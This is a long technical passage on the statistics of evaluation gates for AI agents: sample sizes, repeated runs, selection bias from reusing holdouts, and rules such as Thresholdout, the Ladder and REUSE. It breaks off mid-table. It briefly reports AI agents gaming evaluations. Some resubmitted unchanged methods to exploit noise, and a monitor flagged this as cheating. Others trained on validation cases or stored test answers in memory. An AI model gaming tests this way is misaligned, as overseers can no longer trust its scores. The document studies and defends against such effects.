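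The holdout also has to be large enough to detect the gains that developers can realistically achieve. Let $d$ be the share of cases on which the two versions differ. The standard error of the gain is then about $\sqrt{d/n}$. Suppose the gate should accept a useless change at most 5% of the time, and accept a true gain of $\delta$ 80% of the time. The gain has to clear the 1.645 standard errors that the test demands by another 0.84, which gives

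$$n\approx(1.645+0.84)^2\,\frac{d}{\delta^2}\approx 6.2\,\frac{d}{\delta^2}.$$

| True gain | Cases needed if versions differ on 10% of cases | On 20% | On 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 250 | 490 | 990 |
| 3 points | 690 | 1,370 | 2,750 |
| 1 point | 6,200 | 12,400 | 24,700 |

In the 200-case example, the versions differed on 9% of cases, so the smallest gain the gate could reliably detect was about 5.3 points. Using somewhat different assumptions, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 independent questions, and suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000.

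Evaluators shouldn't count on two versions differing on as few as 9% of cases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models at Meta. With one run per case, the standard error of a paired difference was usually about the same as that of a single score. If both models solve half their cases, this means they get different results on about 25% of cases. Two versions of one agent may be more alike than two different models, but some of their results will differ by chance even if nothing has changed.

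### More runs or more cases

A language model can solve a case on one run and fail it on the next. If evaluators run each case $R$ times and average the results, the variance of the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\mu_w}{R}\right),$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ measures how much the true success rate varies from case to case, and $\mu_w$ is the average variance between runs of the same case. More runs shrink only the second term, while more cases shrink both.

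Suppose an agent always solves 70 of 100 cases and always fails the other 30. Running every case ten times gives 1,000 results, but 900 of them are repeats that add no information about other cases. Entering 1,000 as $n$ would give a standard error of 1.4 points, but the standard error for new cases is still 4.6 points.

Real models can be close to this extreme. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. In about 80% of the pairings of a model with a problem, the model passed all five runs or failed all five. Unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model, and by 23% at most. Treating each model's 495 runs as separate cases gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting results on new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15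 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate. The models ran at a low temperature, a setting that reduces randomness, so extra runs might help more at higher temperatures.

Lowering the temperature does not solve the problem. In Miller's true-or-false example, removing the randomness triples the variance between cases, because a question the model used to get right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right.

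Repeated runs are more useful for comparing similar versions, because pairing their results case by case cancels much of the difference between cases but leaves the randomness of both versions' runs. Wang found that this randomness usually contributed more to the error of a paired comparison than the choice of cases. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, an unpaired comparison needed a difference of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging over many runs reduced it to between 2 and 4. These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, who measured the precision of single scores.

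The number of cases limits how small a difference a gate can detect, however many times each case is run, because a change may help with some kinds of case and hurt with others. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, running each question ten times instead of once reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. By the same formula, unlimited runs would reduce it only to about 6.6.

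An extra run usually costs less than a new case, so the best mix of the two depends on their relative cost. Zhou and colleagues estimate that, on their test, repeating runs becomes worthwhile once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, and that five runs per problem are ideal when a new problem costs about 88 runs. Repeated runs are also the better choice when the claim concerns only the listed cases. For example, a regression suite may test functions that customers rely on, and repeated runs directly measure how reliably each one works.

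The distinction also matters for dangerous-capability gates. If the 30 failures in the earlier example came from ten tasks with three runs each, and runs of the same task always agreed, the evaluators would have only ten independent results, and the upper bound would be 26% instead of 9.5%.

Adding cases doesn't remove every error either. If a language model grades the answers and favours one system's style, it will do so on every new case. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) separates this error from the others and concludes that only adding judges reduces it.

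### A gate that catches only a collapse

Anthropic's study of automated alignment researchers used all three kinds of test: visible scores, a hidden benchmark and a capability gate. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for ways to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying each for about half an hour and sharing their results.

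For each behaviour, the agents tried to raise their scores on three to five benchmarks, which averaged around 200 test examples each. They received the scores but never saw the test examples. A held-out benchmark, which the agents weren't told about, measured the same behaviour with different data or scenarios. On all ten held-out benchmarks, the method that had scored best on the benchmarks the agents worked on beat the untrained model. The researchers then used the held-out scores to choose which of the leading methods to test further. As they point out, this made the held-out benchmark a validation set for that choice, so they used a separate audit by simulated conversation as the final test.

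A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of those cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping that random variation between runs would raise its score. One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the flagged methods is among the study's reported results.

The capability gate was meant to reject methods that improved behaviour by damaging the model's general ability. It used 300 questions from MMLU (academic knowledge), 200 from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 200 from IFEval (following precise instructions). A method failed if the trained model's 95% interval on any of the three tests fell entirely below the untrained model's interval.

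Two intervals stop overlapping only when the drop in score exceeds the sum of their margins. For scores near 70% on 200 cases, each margin is about 6.4 points, so a drop of up to 12.7 points can pass the gate. Chen and colleagues put the limit at roughly 11 to 13 points and say the gate "rules out a collapse rather than certifying that capability is unchanged".

The reported methods all passed the gate, and most did little harm to knowledge or mathematics. MMLU scores held steady or rose in eight of the ten main runs and GSM8K scores did so in seven, although one GSM8K score fell by 10 points. IFEval scores fell in all ten runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A drop in every run is hard to attribute to chance, even though the runs shared the same prompts and some started from the same model. The gate therefore probably passed models that had become worse at following instructions.

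A paired comparison would have been more sensitive. By Wang's rule of thumb, a one-sided paired test on the same 200 prompts would detect drops of about 6 points or more, so it would probably have flagged the five largest drops. The gate also rejected a method only if the data proved harm, whereas a no-regression gate should require evidence that the method does no harm. This made a less precise test easier to pass. With 50 cases per benchmark instead of 200, a method could have passed with a drop of up to about 25 points.

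A claim of "unchanged" requires the opposite rule. Evaluators decide in advance the largest loss they would accept, say 3 points, and pass the model only if the lower bound on the change is above minus 3. Under this rule, a small test makes passing harder. If the two models' results differed on 25% of cases, a truly unchanged model would need about 1,700 cases for an 80% chance of passing. MMLU has enough questions for this, with 14,042 in its test split. Chen and colleagues kept the sets small so that the gate could check every submitted method within minutes. That makes sense for screening hundreds of methods, but they could have run a larger test on the ten they reported.

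*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) takes the stricter approach. It uses paired comparisons and sets in advance how far two models can differ and still count as equivalent. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise, to check that the method doesn't report a change when there is none.

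## Why scores rise on a test set that is used again and again

The margins in the previous section apply to a candidate that evaluators test once. Most gates test many candidates on the same holdout, and scores on it then tend to rise faster than ability, for three reasons. The first is selection bias, and the second is that every test gives a useless candidate another chance to pass. Both would happen even if the developers had written all their candidates before the first test. The third, adaptive reuse, arises only when the developers know how earlier candidates did, and in theory it can do far more damage than the other two.

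### Picking the best of several

Suppose a team writes 20 variants of an agent's instructions and tests each of them once on 100 cases. All 20 have a true pass rate of 70%, so each score has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Some variants will score 65% and others 75%, and the team keeps the one with the highest score. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, that score exceeds the true rate on average by

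$$\kappa_K\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $\kappa_K$ is the average size of the largest of $K$ random draws from a standard normal curve. For 20 variants $\kappa_K$ is about 1.87, which makes the excess 8.6 points. The team would report about 79% for an agent that solves 70% of cases.

| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score, 100 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 points | 0.8 points |
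| 5 | 5.3 points | 1.7 points |
| 20 | 8.6 points | 2.7 points |
| 100 | 11.5 points | 3.6 points |

The excess is smaller if the variants are alike. An unusually hard test set lowers all 20 scores together and gives no variant an advantage, so the excess comes only from the part of the error that differs between variants. If any two variants get different results on a share $d$ of the $n$ cases, that part has a standard error of $\sqrt{d/(2n)}$. Independent variants with a pass rate of 70% would differ on 42% of cases. If they differ on only 10%, the excess falls from 8.6 points to 4.2.

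Variants usually also differ in real ability. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that covers this. If the true pass rates have a standard deviation of $s$, and the part of the error that differs between variants has a standard deviation of $e$, the best score is too high on average by

$$\kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}.$$

With 20 variants and $s=e=4.6$ points, the winner appears to be about 12 points better than the average variant, and half of that lead is real. The team was right to choose the winner, but should expect it to score lower on fresh cases.

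Companies can use this effect to climb a public ranking. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) names Meta, Google and Amazon as the main beneficiaries. In its simulations, testing ten variants raised the highest score by about 100 points, enough on the Arena's scale to win about 64% of votes against an otherwise equal model. Part of such a rise would be real if the variants differed in quality. The paper's experiments on the live site are clearer evidence of the effect of selection alone, because submitting several variants gave an advantage even when the underlying models were identical.

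Picking one result from many can make a dangerous-capability gate overstate or understate the danger. Evaluators who try 20 prompts and report the most successful one will overstate it somewhat, which is the safer mistake. A company that trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest danger score will understate it. If every version has a true success rate of 30% and is tested on 100 dangerous tasks, the lowest of the 20 scores will be around 21%.

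### Testing many times

Repeated testing causes selection bias in the winning score, and it also makes a gate more likely to make a wrong decision at some point. If a gate accepts a useless candidate 5% of the time, and developers submit 20 useless candidates with independent errors, the probability that it accepts at least one is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The agents in Anthropic's study that resubmitted unchanged methods were trying to exploit this. The coding company's result of 14 wins and three losses, with a p-value of 0.006, is also weaker evidence if it was the best of many. With 20 useless versions, the chance of at least one result that good would be about 12%.

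For candidates that developers fix in advance, the problem grows slowly. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, puts the chance that a single score is off by more than $\tau$ at no more than $2e^{-2n\tau^2}$. The chance that any of $k$ scores is off by that much is at most $k$ times as large. Setting this equal to an acceptable error rate $\delta$ and solving for $\tau$ gives

$$\tau=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

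The bound grows roughly as $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of candidates and $n$ the number of cases. With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, it is 4.3 percentage points for one candidate, 5.8 for 20 and 7.3 for 1,000.

### Designing candidates from earlier results

This calculation assumes that developers write every candidate without knowing any results from the holdout. If they know some of those results, the error can grow much faster, even if they never see any of the holdout cases.

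Suppose a developer knows none of the answers to a test of 1,000 true-or-false questions. The developer fills in 100 answer sheets at random and learns the score of each. The scores scatter around 50%, and the best is about 54% because of ordinary selection bias. The developer then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, which raises the average score to about 51.3%. If the developer fills in one last sheet with the majority answer to each question, it scores about 60%, because the sheets' small advantages over chance add up. With 1,000 random sheets, the majority answers would score about 79%, although the best single sheet would score only about 55%. The developer would still score about 50% on new questions.

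In this example the excess grows roughly as $\sqrt{k/n}$ until it nears its maximum. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) expresses the same difference as the number of cases needed. If evaluators report plain averages, that number grows with the logarithm of the number of questions when analysts fix the questions in advance, but in direct proportion to the number of questions when they choose them adaptively. One adaptive step can be enough to cause the harm, as in the majority vote. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the guarantee for adaptive testing "exponentially worse in k".

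The bound is larger when developers act on test results because it has to cover more candidates. When they fix $k$ candidates in advance, it has to cover $k$ scores. When they receive a yes or no after each test and act on it, each sequence of answers can lead to a different final candidate. There are up to $2^k$ such sequences after $k$ tests, and the bound has to cover every possible final candidate. The logarithm of $2^k$ is proportional to $k$, so $\sqrt{\log k/n}$ becomes $\sqrt{k/n}$. Numerical scores allow even more sequences.

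These bounds offer little reassurance for heavily used sets. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of ARC Prize had reported about 10,000 scores on one set of 100 private tasks by 2024 and acknowledged the risk of overfitting. At that scale, the bound for candidates fixed in advance is about 25 points, and the adaptive bound gives no guarantee. *The Ladder* (2015) notes that Kaggle limits how often competitors can submit and how precisely it reports scores. Statisticians have designed stricter rules, such as the Ladder and Thresholdout.

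The adaptive bound describes the worst case. Engineers don't normally combine random answer sheets, so experiments are needed to measure how much real developers overfit.

### Small sets in self-improvement loops

Hu and Tang studied loops in which a small language model rewrites its own instructions. In each of 20 generations, the model receives its current instructions and four of its mistakes, and writes four new versions. The loop tests them on the same selection set every generation and keeps the best one if it scores higher than the current instructions, a rule called greedy acceptance. The researchers checked the results on 600 cases that the loops never used. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting messages from bank customers (Banking77) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

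The researchers wrote down their hypotheses and design before the main study. The study had eight runs for each rule and set size in four combinations of model and task. The mistakes shown to the model came from a separate pool, so a larger selection set made the scores more precise without giving the model more to learn from.

With 16 selection cases, the final score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points, depending on the model and task. With 256 cases, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Part of this excess could have been present from the start, if the selection set happened to suit the original instructions. The optimism gap, which is the gain on the reused set minus the gain on fresh cases, excludes that part. Over the last ten generations, it averaged 13.6 points with 16 cases, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. On Banking77, in loops with 16 cases, the score on the selection set rose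 by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6.

A larger selection set sometimes led to better instructions too. On TREC, the smaller model gained 24.2 points on held-out cases with 256 selection cases, and 13.7 with 16. On GSM8K, the size of the selection set made no clear difference, and no version of the loop gained more than about 3 points.

In separate runs, Hu and Tang tested every proposed rewrite on held-out cases. The first rewrite often helped, since the original instructions were a single sentence. After that, only 4 to 39% of rewrites improved on the current version. This makes selection less reliable, because a harmful rewrite can pass only by luck. Suppose a rewrite lowers the true score by 3 points, and the measured change has a standard error of 3 points. The rewrite will appear to raise the score about 16% of the time, by an average of 1.6 points.

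A stricter gate seems the natural remedy, but none of the rules that Hu and Tang tried did better than greedy acceptance over whole runs. They tested three alternatives:

- A significance test accepted a rewrite only if its wins over the incumbent were unlikely to be luck. On TREC with 16 cases, it ended 7.4 points below greedy acceptance with the smaller model and 12.3 points below with the larger one.
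- A confirmation rule chose the best rewrite on half of the selection set and tested it on the other half. With 16 cases, it ended 1.6 points below greedy acceptance on average, a difference that could be chance.
- A rule calibrated on earlier runs discounted each measured gain by how often rewrites had turned out to be harmful. It ended 2.1 points below on average, which was also not statistically significant.

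The significance test failed largely because the set was small. With 16 cases, a rewrite needs at least five wins and no losses, a measured gain of 31 points, to reach a p-value below 0.05. Few real improvements are that large. Greedy acceptance may also be stricter than it looks, because an incumbent that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score and later candidates have to beat it. Hu and Tang found a pattern consistent with this but did not isolate the cause. They also note that their pooled comparison could reliably detect only improvements of about 3.2 points or more, so a smaller benefit is possible.

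The problem also affects GEPA and MIPROv2, programs that optimise prompts by testing candidates on a validation set. With 16 validation cases and a budget of 1,000 evaluations, GEPA's validation scores rose by 38.8 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77, but its scores on held-out cases rose by only 19.2 and 1.2. With 256 validation cases, the validation and held-out gains differed by no more than 3 points. GEPA's final prompts were not detectably worse with the small set, because each candidate took fewer evaluations to test and GEPA could try many more of them. A small set can therefore be good enough for finding prompts, as long as nobody treats its score as the result.

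Hu and Tang's most practical finding is that a small audit set removes the average bias from the reported gain. They tested the original and current instructions on 64 cases that the loop had never used for selection. This also reduced the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7, and it used a tenth of the resources of the loop's own tests. An error of 5.7 points is still about as large as many of the gains, so a gate that has to detect small improvements needs a few hundred audit cases.

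Scores become even less reliable when the loop can also read the cases on which it is judged. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) reports a stress test on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. An agent used the same 20 questions to find its mistakes and to decide which changes to keep. Averaged across five runs, its score on those questions rose by 24.4 points over ten rounds. Its score on 100 test questions was up 5.1 points after the first round, but by the tenth it was 2.2 points below where it started. That loss could be chance on a test of this size, but the optimism gap, the 26.6-point difference between the two changes over ten rounds, is much too large to be.

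One change from the experiment shows how this happens. After getting a question about a Lady Gaga remix album wrong, the agent stored the question in its memory with the correct answer. It then got the same question right, and the gate accepted the change. But the agent retrieved this memory for any question that shared enough words with it, which reduced the number of passages the agent could read. One test question, about a South Korean band's debut album, contained the word "album", so the agent retrieved the memory and lost the passage about who had formed the band. Across the test set, the change made 13 answers worse and none better.

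In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used a pool of 200 validation cases and drew up to 40 for each decision. On average, 46% of the changes that greedy acceptance let through still failed to improve the score on 300 test cases. In one round, it accepted a change to a coding agent that raised the scores on four problems and lowered them on two. If gains and losses were equally likely, at least four of the six would be gains about a third of the time. On the test set, the share of checks that the agent's programs passed fell from 75% to 67%.

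Unlike Hu and Tang, Gao and colleagues found a statistical gate that did better than greedy acceptance. Their gate, which limits the share of bad changes over a whole run, reduced that 46% to 3%. The final gain averaged 24.8 points, compared with 23.6 for greedy acceptance, and was higher in four of the six combinations of model and task. The advantage is small, and the researchers had given the agents obvious weaknesses to repair, which makes useful changes easier to recognise. In both studies, greedy acceptance let in many harmful changes, but it is still unclear how much a better rule improves the final system.

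### Large test sets that survived years of reuse

For years, researchers tuned image classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and theory suggested that much of their apparent progress might be overfitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. They followed the original collection and labelling procedures as closely as they could, then tested models from about a decade of research on the old and new sets.

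Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet. A drop like this can come from overfitting to the old set, a difference in difficulty between the sets, or chance in drawing the new one. The new sets were large enough to rule out chance as the main cause. To separate the other two, Recht and colleagues compared older and newer models. If years of tuning had mostly fitted models to the old test set, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy.

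Newer models lost less accuracy on the new test sets than older ones did. On ImageNet, the newest of the leading models scored 26.4 points higher than AlexNet, from 2012, on the old set and 28.2 points higher on the new one. On CIFAR-10, each point of progress on the old set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new set. The order of the models hardly changed. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) had reported the same pattern in an earlier version of the CIFAR-10 experiment. The researchers conclude that the new images were slightly harder, and they recovered almost the original ImageNet scores by choosing only the easiest new images.

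This is strong evidence that the progress was real, though it doesn't rule out a small amount of overfitting common to all the models. It is more reassuring for promotion gates, which depend on which model is better, because the ranking of the models carried over to the new images. Gates with a fixed pass mark depend on the score itself, which fell by more than 10 points on ImageNet even without much overfitting.

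Kaggle's competitions allow a cleaner comparison, because the public and final rankings use two parts of the same test data. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared them systematically and found little overfitting, although Dwork and colleagues had cited Kaggle in 2015 as clear evidence that reuse leads to it. According to one reviewer in the paper's published NeurIPS reviews (2019), the paper suggests that small test sets might be one reason for the exceptions. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also shows that the gap between public and final scores varies a good deal between competitions.

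### Why reuse did so little harm

One explanation is that the models were so alike. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) shows that image classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, and proves that a test set stays reliable through more reuse when they do. The same effect reduced the excess from 8.6 points to 4.2 among the 20 variants. Similar models can still improve on one another, since two that agree on 85% of images can differ in accuracy by up to 15 points.

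Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, propose another explanation, which is that successful methods are usually simple to describe. A researcher may look at hundreds of scores and still end up with a familiar type of model with a few standard settings. Few methods have short descriptions, so there are few opportunities to fit the quirks of a test set. If the description comes from a list of $M$ possibilities fixed in advance, the bound for candidates fixed in advance applies, with $M$ in place of $k$.

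Bertran and colleagues tested this with AI agents, which, unlike human researchers, can start again with no memory of earlier results. An agent built on Claude Opus developed models for eight tasks, including image recognition and language modelling. It could see its overall scores on a validation set but not the individual cases. Its validation and holdout scores stayed close on all eight tasks.

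Another agent then summarised the winning method in at most 32 tokens, or about two dozen words. A fresh agent received this summary and the training data, and tried to rebuild the model without access to the validation set. It came within 5% of the original score, or exceeded it, in 38 of 41 attempts. Without a summary, it only matched the first agent's earliest attempts, so the summaries carried the useful information.

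Bertran and colleagues also tested agents that were told only whether each new model was the best so far. These agents did as well as those that received full scores, or slightly better. With at most 50 tests and seven improvements, only about 14 million sequences of answers can lead to the seventh improvement, far fewer than the $2^{49}$ possible without the limit on improvements. For a validation set of 5,000 cases, this keeps the error to at most 4.7 points with 95% confidence. They measured differences of between 0 and 1.9 points.

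The researchers then tried to make the agents overfit by telling them to maximise validation accuracy at all costs and giving them the validation cases. For several tasks they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. Some agents trained on the validation cases. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Fresh agents working from short summaries failed to reproduce any of those 38 results, and failed on 6 of the other 64. This supports the explanation, since a summary of a few dozen words cannot contain the answers to thousands of cases. Evaluators who suspect overfitting could test for it the same way. The test would miss answers that the model had already memorised in training, because a fresh copy would know them too.

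### Set size and detailed feedback

Differences in the size of the reused set and in how much the developers could learn from it explain most of the disagreement between these studies.

| Study | Cases in the reused set | What developers could learn from it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recht and colleagues | 10,000 (CIFAR-10) and 50,000 (ImageNet) | Everything, because the sets were public | Ranking almost unchanged on new images |
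| Bertran and colleagues, normal runs | 5,000 or more | Overall score, or yes or no | Little overfitting |
| Bertran and colleagues, stress test | Smaller in several tasks | All cases and answers | Large gap at 38 of 102 checkpoints |
| Hu and Tang | 16 to 256 | Which candidates scored best | Score 13 to 20 points too high with 16 cases, 1 to 5 with 256 |
| Gao and colleagues, stress test | 20 | All cases and answers | Gain of 24 points on the reused set and none on the test |

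Picking the best score inflates it more on a small test set, because scores there vary more by chance. At a pass rate of 70%, a single score has a standard error of about 11 points on 16 cases, 3 points on 256 and 0.2 points on 50,000. The best score among 20 equally good candidates would be more than 20 points too high on the smallest set and less than half a point too high on the largest. The guarantee for yes-or-no feedback also weakens as the set gets smaller, with the bound rising from 4.7 points on 5,000 cases to 23 points on 200 and 83 points on 16.

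Detailed feedback lets developers fit their systems to individual test cases. An overall score contains little information about any one case, but developers can put a list of questions and answers directly into an agent's memory or training data. The ImageNet labels were public, but convention kept researchers from training on them, so access alone doesn't lead to fitting. An automated optimiser follows such a convention only if someone builds it in.

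Hu and Tang's results show that a small set is enough to cause the problem, since their models never learned from the selection cases. The separate effect of detailed feedback is less certain, because Bertran and colleagues changed the instructions, the access and sometimes the size of the set together, and Gao and colleagues did not repeat their stress test with hidden cases. Still, the stored Lady Gaga answer leaves little doubt that case-level feedback can raise scores on the reused set without raising them on other cases.

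Gates for agents usually resemble the small-set experiments more than ImageNet. Their cases are expensive to write and run, so a holdout may have only a few dozen or a few hundred. An automated loop can also test more candidates in a day than a research group once did in a year.

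## Rules that let one holdout serve many decisions

Developers who improve an agent in a loop may have to make a hundred decisions with a few hundred cases. If they see every exact score, the worst-case error after that many tests is too large to rely on the results. Using new cases for every decision would solve this, but few teams have the resources to collect that many. Researchers have instead designed rules that limit what each test reveals about the holdout, since developers can fit a system to hidden cases only through what they learn about those cases.

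The feedback in these rules ranges from approximate scores to a yes or no. With less feedback, the same cases can support more decisions, but developers must rely more on the development set to guide their next attempt.

### Thresholdout

Thresholdout is an algorithm that stands between the developers and the holdout. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed it for analysts who also have a training set that they can study freely, much as engineers use a development set. For each model that a developer submits, the algorithm works as follows:

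1. It computes the model's average score on the training set and on the holdout.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, it returns the training score.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The threshold is noisy too. Suppose it is about 4 points. A developer whose model scores 72% on the training set and 70% on the holdout gets back 72% and learns only that the two scores are close. If the scores are 80% and 70%, the developer gets a noisy version of the holdout score, such as 70.6%, and the budget shrinks by one.

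The idea of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without exposing any member. The noise is large enough that replacing one holdout case would hardly change the probability of any answer. The answers therefore reveal little about individual cases, however a developer combines them.

Suppose developers submit $m$ models and the budget is $B$. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\beta$, every answer is within $\tau$ of the true score until $B$ of the models have training scores that are off by more than $\tau/2$. The number of holdout cases this requires is of the order of

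$$\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau^2}\cdot\min\left\{B,\ \sqrt{B\,\ln\frac{\ln(m/\beta)}{\tau}}\right\}.$$

The number of models appears only inside logarithms, much as it does for candidates fixed in advance, so developers can submit an enormous number of models as long as few of them overfit. But the hidden constants are huge. For 100 models, an error of at most 5 points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the formulas in the proof require about 5.5 million cases. The researchers did not intend those settings for direct use and chose looser ones for their experiment.

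That experiment used random data. The training set and the holdout each had 10,000 cases, and each case had 10,000 attributes and a label. The attributes had no connection with the label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in each. From these, the analyst picked the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set and combined their votes in a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, because the analyst had used the holdout to choose the attributes. When the analyst did the same through Thresholdout, with a threshold of 4 points, the reported accuracy stayed close to the true 50%. In a second version, 20 attributes were weakly related to the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout.

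Thresholdout suits some gates badly. The coding company's agent scored 70% on the development set and 61% on the holdout. That 9-point gap exceeds a 4-point threshold, so the first test would have used part of the budget. Later versions would probably do the same, because the engineers kept tuning on the same 360 cases. The algorithm uses the least budget when development scores are usually accurate, and months of work on a development set tend to make them inaccurate. An answer that may be 4 points off is also of little use to a promotion gate that has to detect gains of 2 or 3 points.

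### The Ladder

The organisers of a competition mainly need to know which model is best, so they don't need an accurate score for every entry. Blum and Hardt's algorithm, *The Ladder*, uses this fact. It stores the best score so far. If a new model beats that score on the holdout by more than a fixed step $\eta$, the algorithm rounds the new score to the nearest multiple of $\eta$, then stores and reports it. Otherwise it reports the old best again. With a step of 2 points and a best score of 70%, a developer whose model scores 71.4% sees 70%, and one whose model scores 72.7% sees 72%.

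The step limits how much developers can learn from the holdout. With a step of 5 points, the reported score can rise at most about 20 times, however many models they submit. Between rises, they learn only that no new model has improved enough to raise the score. The notes *the ladder mechanism for ml competitions* describe all possible exchanges between a developer and the algorithm as a tree, and the step keeps the number of branches small.

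With 100 submissions, 10,000 cases and a step of 5 points, counting the branches of the tree shows with 95% confidence that no holdout score is off by more than about 5.4 points. If developers saw exact scores, the same method would give a bound of about 21 points. The displayed best score can also be up to 5 points below the real best.

A smaller step reduces this lag but adds branches to the tree. At the best compromise, the error shrinks as $1/n^{1/3}$, ignoring logarithms, so halving it takes eight times as many cases, compared with four times as many for a single score. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, describes a randomised version whose error shrinks as $1/n^{0.4}$, which reduces the factor of eight to about 5.7. He also shows that any further improvement would mean progress on the general problem of adaptive testing, which has been stalled for years.

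The general problem is harder because it requires a valid answer to every question. *Climbing a shaky ladder* explains that, under standard assumptions about which computations are hard, no efficient algorithm can give even roughly valid answers to more than about $n^2$ adaptive questions. The Ladder avoids this limit by tracking only the best model.

Developers can get around the Ladder by opening several accounts, because each account has its own best score and so gets its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that with $M$ accounts, keeping the error below $\epsilon$ takes a number of cases proportional to $M/\epsilon^3$, again ignoring logarithms. A company that runs ten improvement loops on the same holdout and shares the results among them is in the same position as a competitor with ten accounts.

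Blum and Hardt tested their algorithm on real submissions from a Kaggle competition and found that its rankings remained useful. The main drawback for a promotion gate is that the step blocks small improvements. If the step is 3 points and a loop discards every rejected change, the loop will lose ten changes worth 1 point each. It has to combine small changes on the development set and submit them together.

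### Yes-or-no answers

Dwork and colleagues also describe SparseValidate, which gives even less feedback. The developer asks yes-or-no questions about the holdout, such as whether a model's score there is more than 5 points below its score on the training set. There are separate limits on the number of questions and the number of yes answers.

The second budget matters because it limits the number of possible answer sequences. There are $2^{99}$ possible sequences of 99 unrestricted yes-or-no answers, but fewer than 170,000 if at most three answers can be yes. The chance of a wrong answer to the next question is at most the number of possible sequences multiplied by the chance of a wrong answer to a question fixed in advance. A question whose answer is almost always the same reveals little, so evaluators can answer it many times.

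The Generic Holdout, which Nakkiran and Błasiok proposed in 2018, applies this to a search that needs only one success. Developers explore one part of the data freely, and learn from the other part only whether a hypothesis passes. If the search ends at the first pass, each candidate is tested only after all earlier ones have failed. The developers could in principle have listed all the candidates in advance, so the bound for fixed candidates applies. With 1,000 cases and 1,000 candidates, that bound was 7.3 points. This works well for a project that needs one model to pass a fixed threshold, but it doesn't cover a loop that builds on each accepted change.

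### REUSE

Sun and colleagues extend the counting to loops that accept many changes. In their framework, REUSE, the proposer (the program that writes candidate changes) can use the development set without restriction. It receives only one piece of information from the holdout, which is the candidate, if any, that the gate promoted in each round. The gate compares each candidate with the incumbent by the exact sign test, at a significance level that becomes stricter as the run goes on.

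For any fixed history of gate decisions, such as "the gate promoted the second candidate in round 3 and rejected everything else", the development data and the proposer's random choices determine the next candidates. The holdout cases have no further influence on those candidates, so a test of them is an ordinary valid test. The actual run follows just one of the possible histories. If the error rates of all the tests in all the histories add up to at most $\alpha$, the chance of any false promotion in the whole run is also at most $\alpha$.

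In round $t$, after $p$ promotions and with $K$ candidates per round, REUSE gives each comparison an error budget of

$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\cdot(p+1)(p+2)\cdot\binom{t-1}{p}\cdot K^{p}\cdot K}.$$

The fractions $1/[t(t+1)]$ add up to 1 over all rounds $t$, and the fractions $1/[(p+1)(p+2)]$ do the same over all numbers of promotions $p$, so nobody has to decide the run's length in advance. The remaining factors count histories. The table shows how they divide the budget with four candidates per round.

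| Divisor | What it accounts for | Round 1 | Round 10, after two promotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t(t+1)$ | Tests in other rounds | 2 | 110 |
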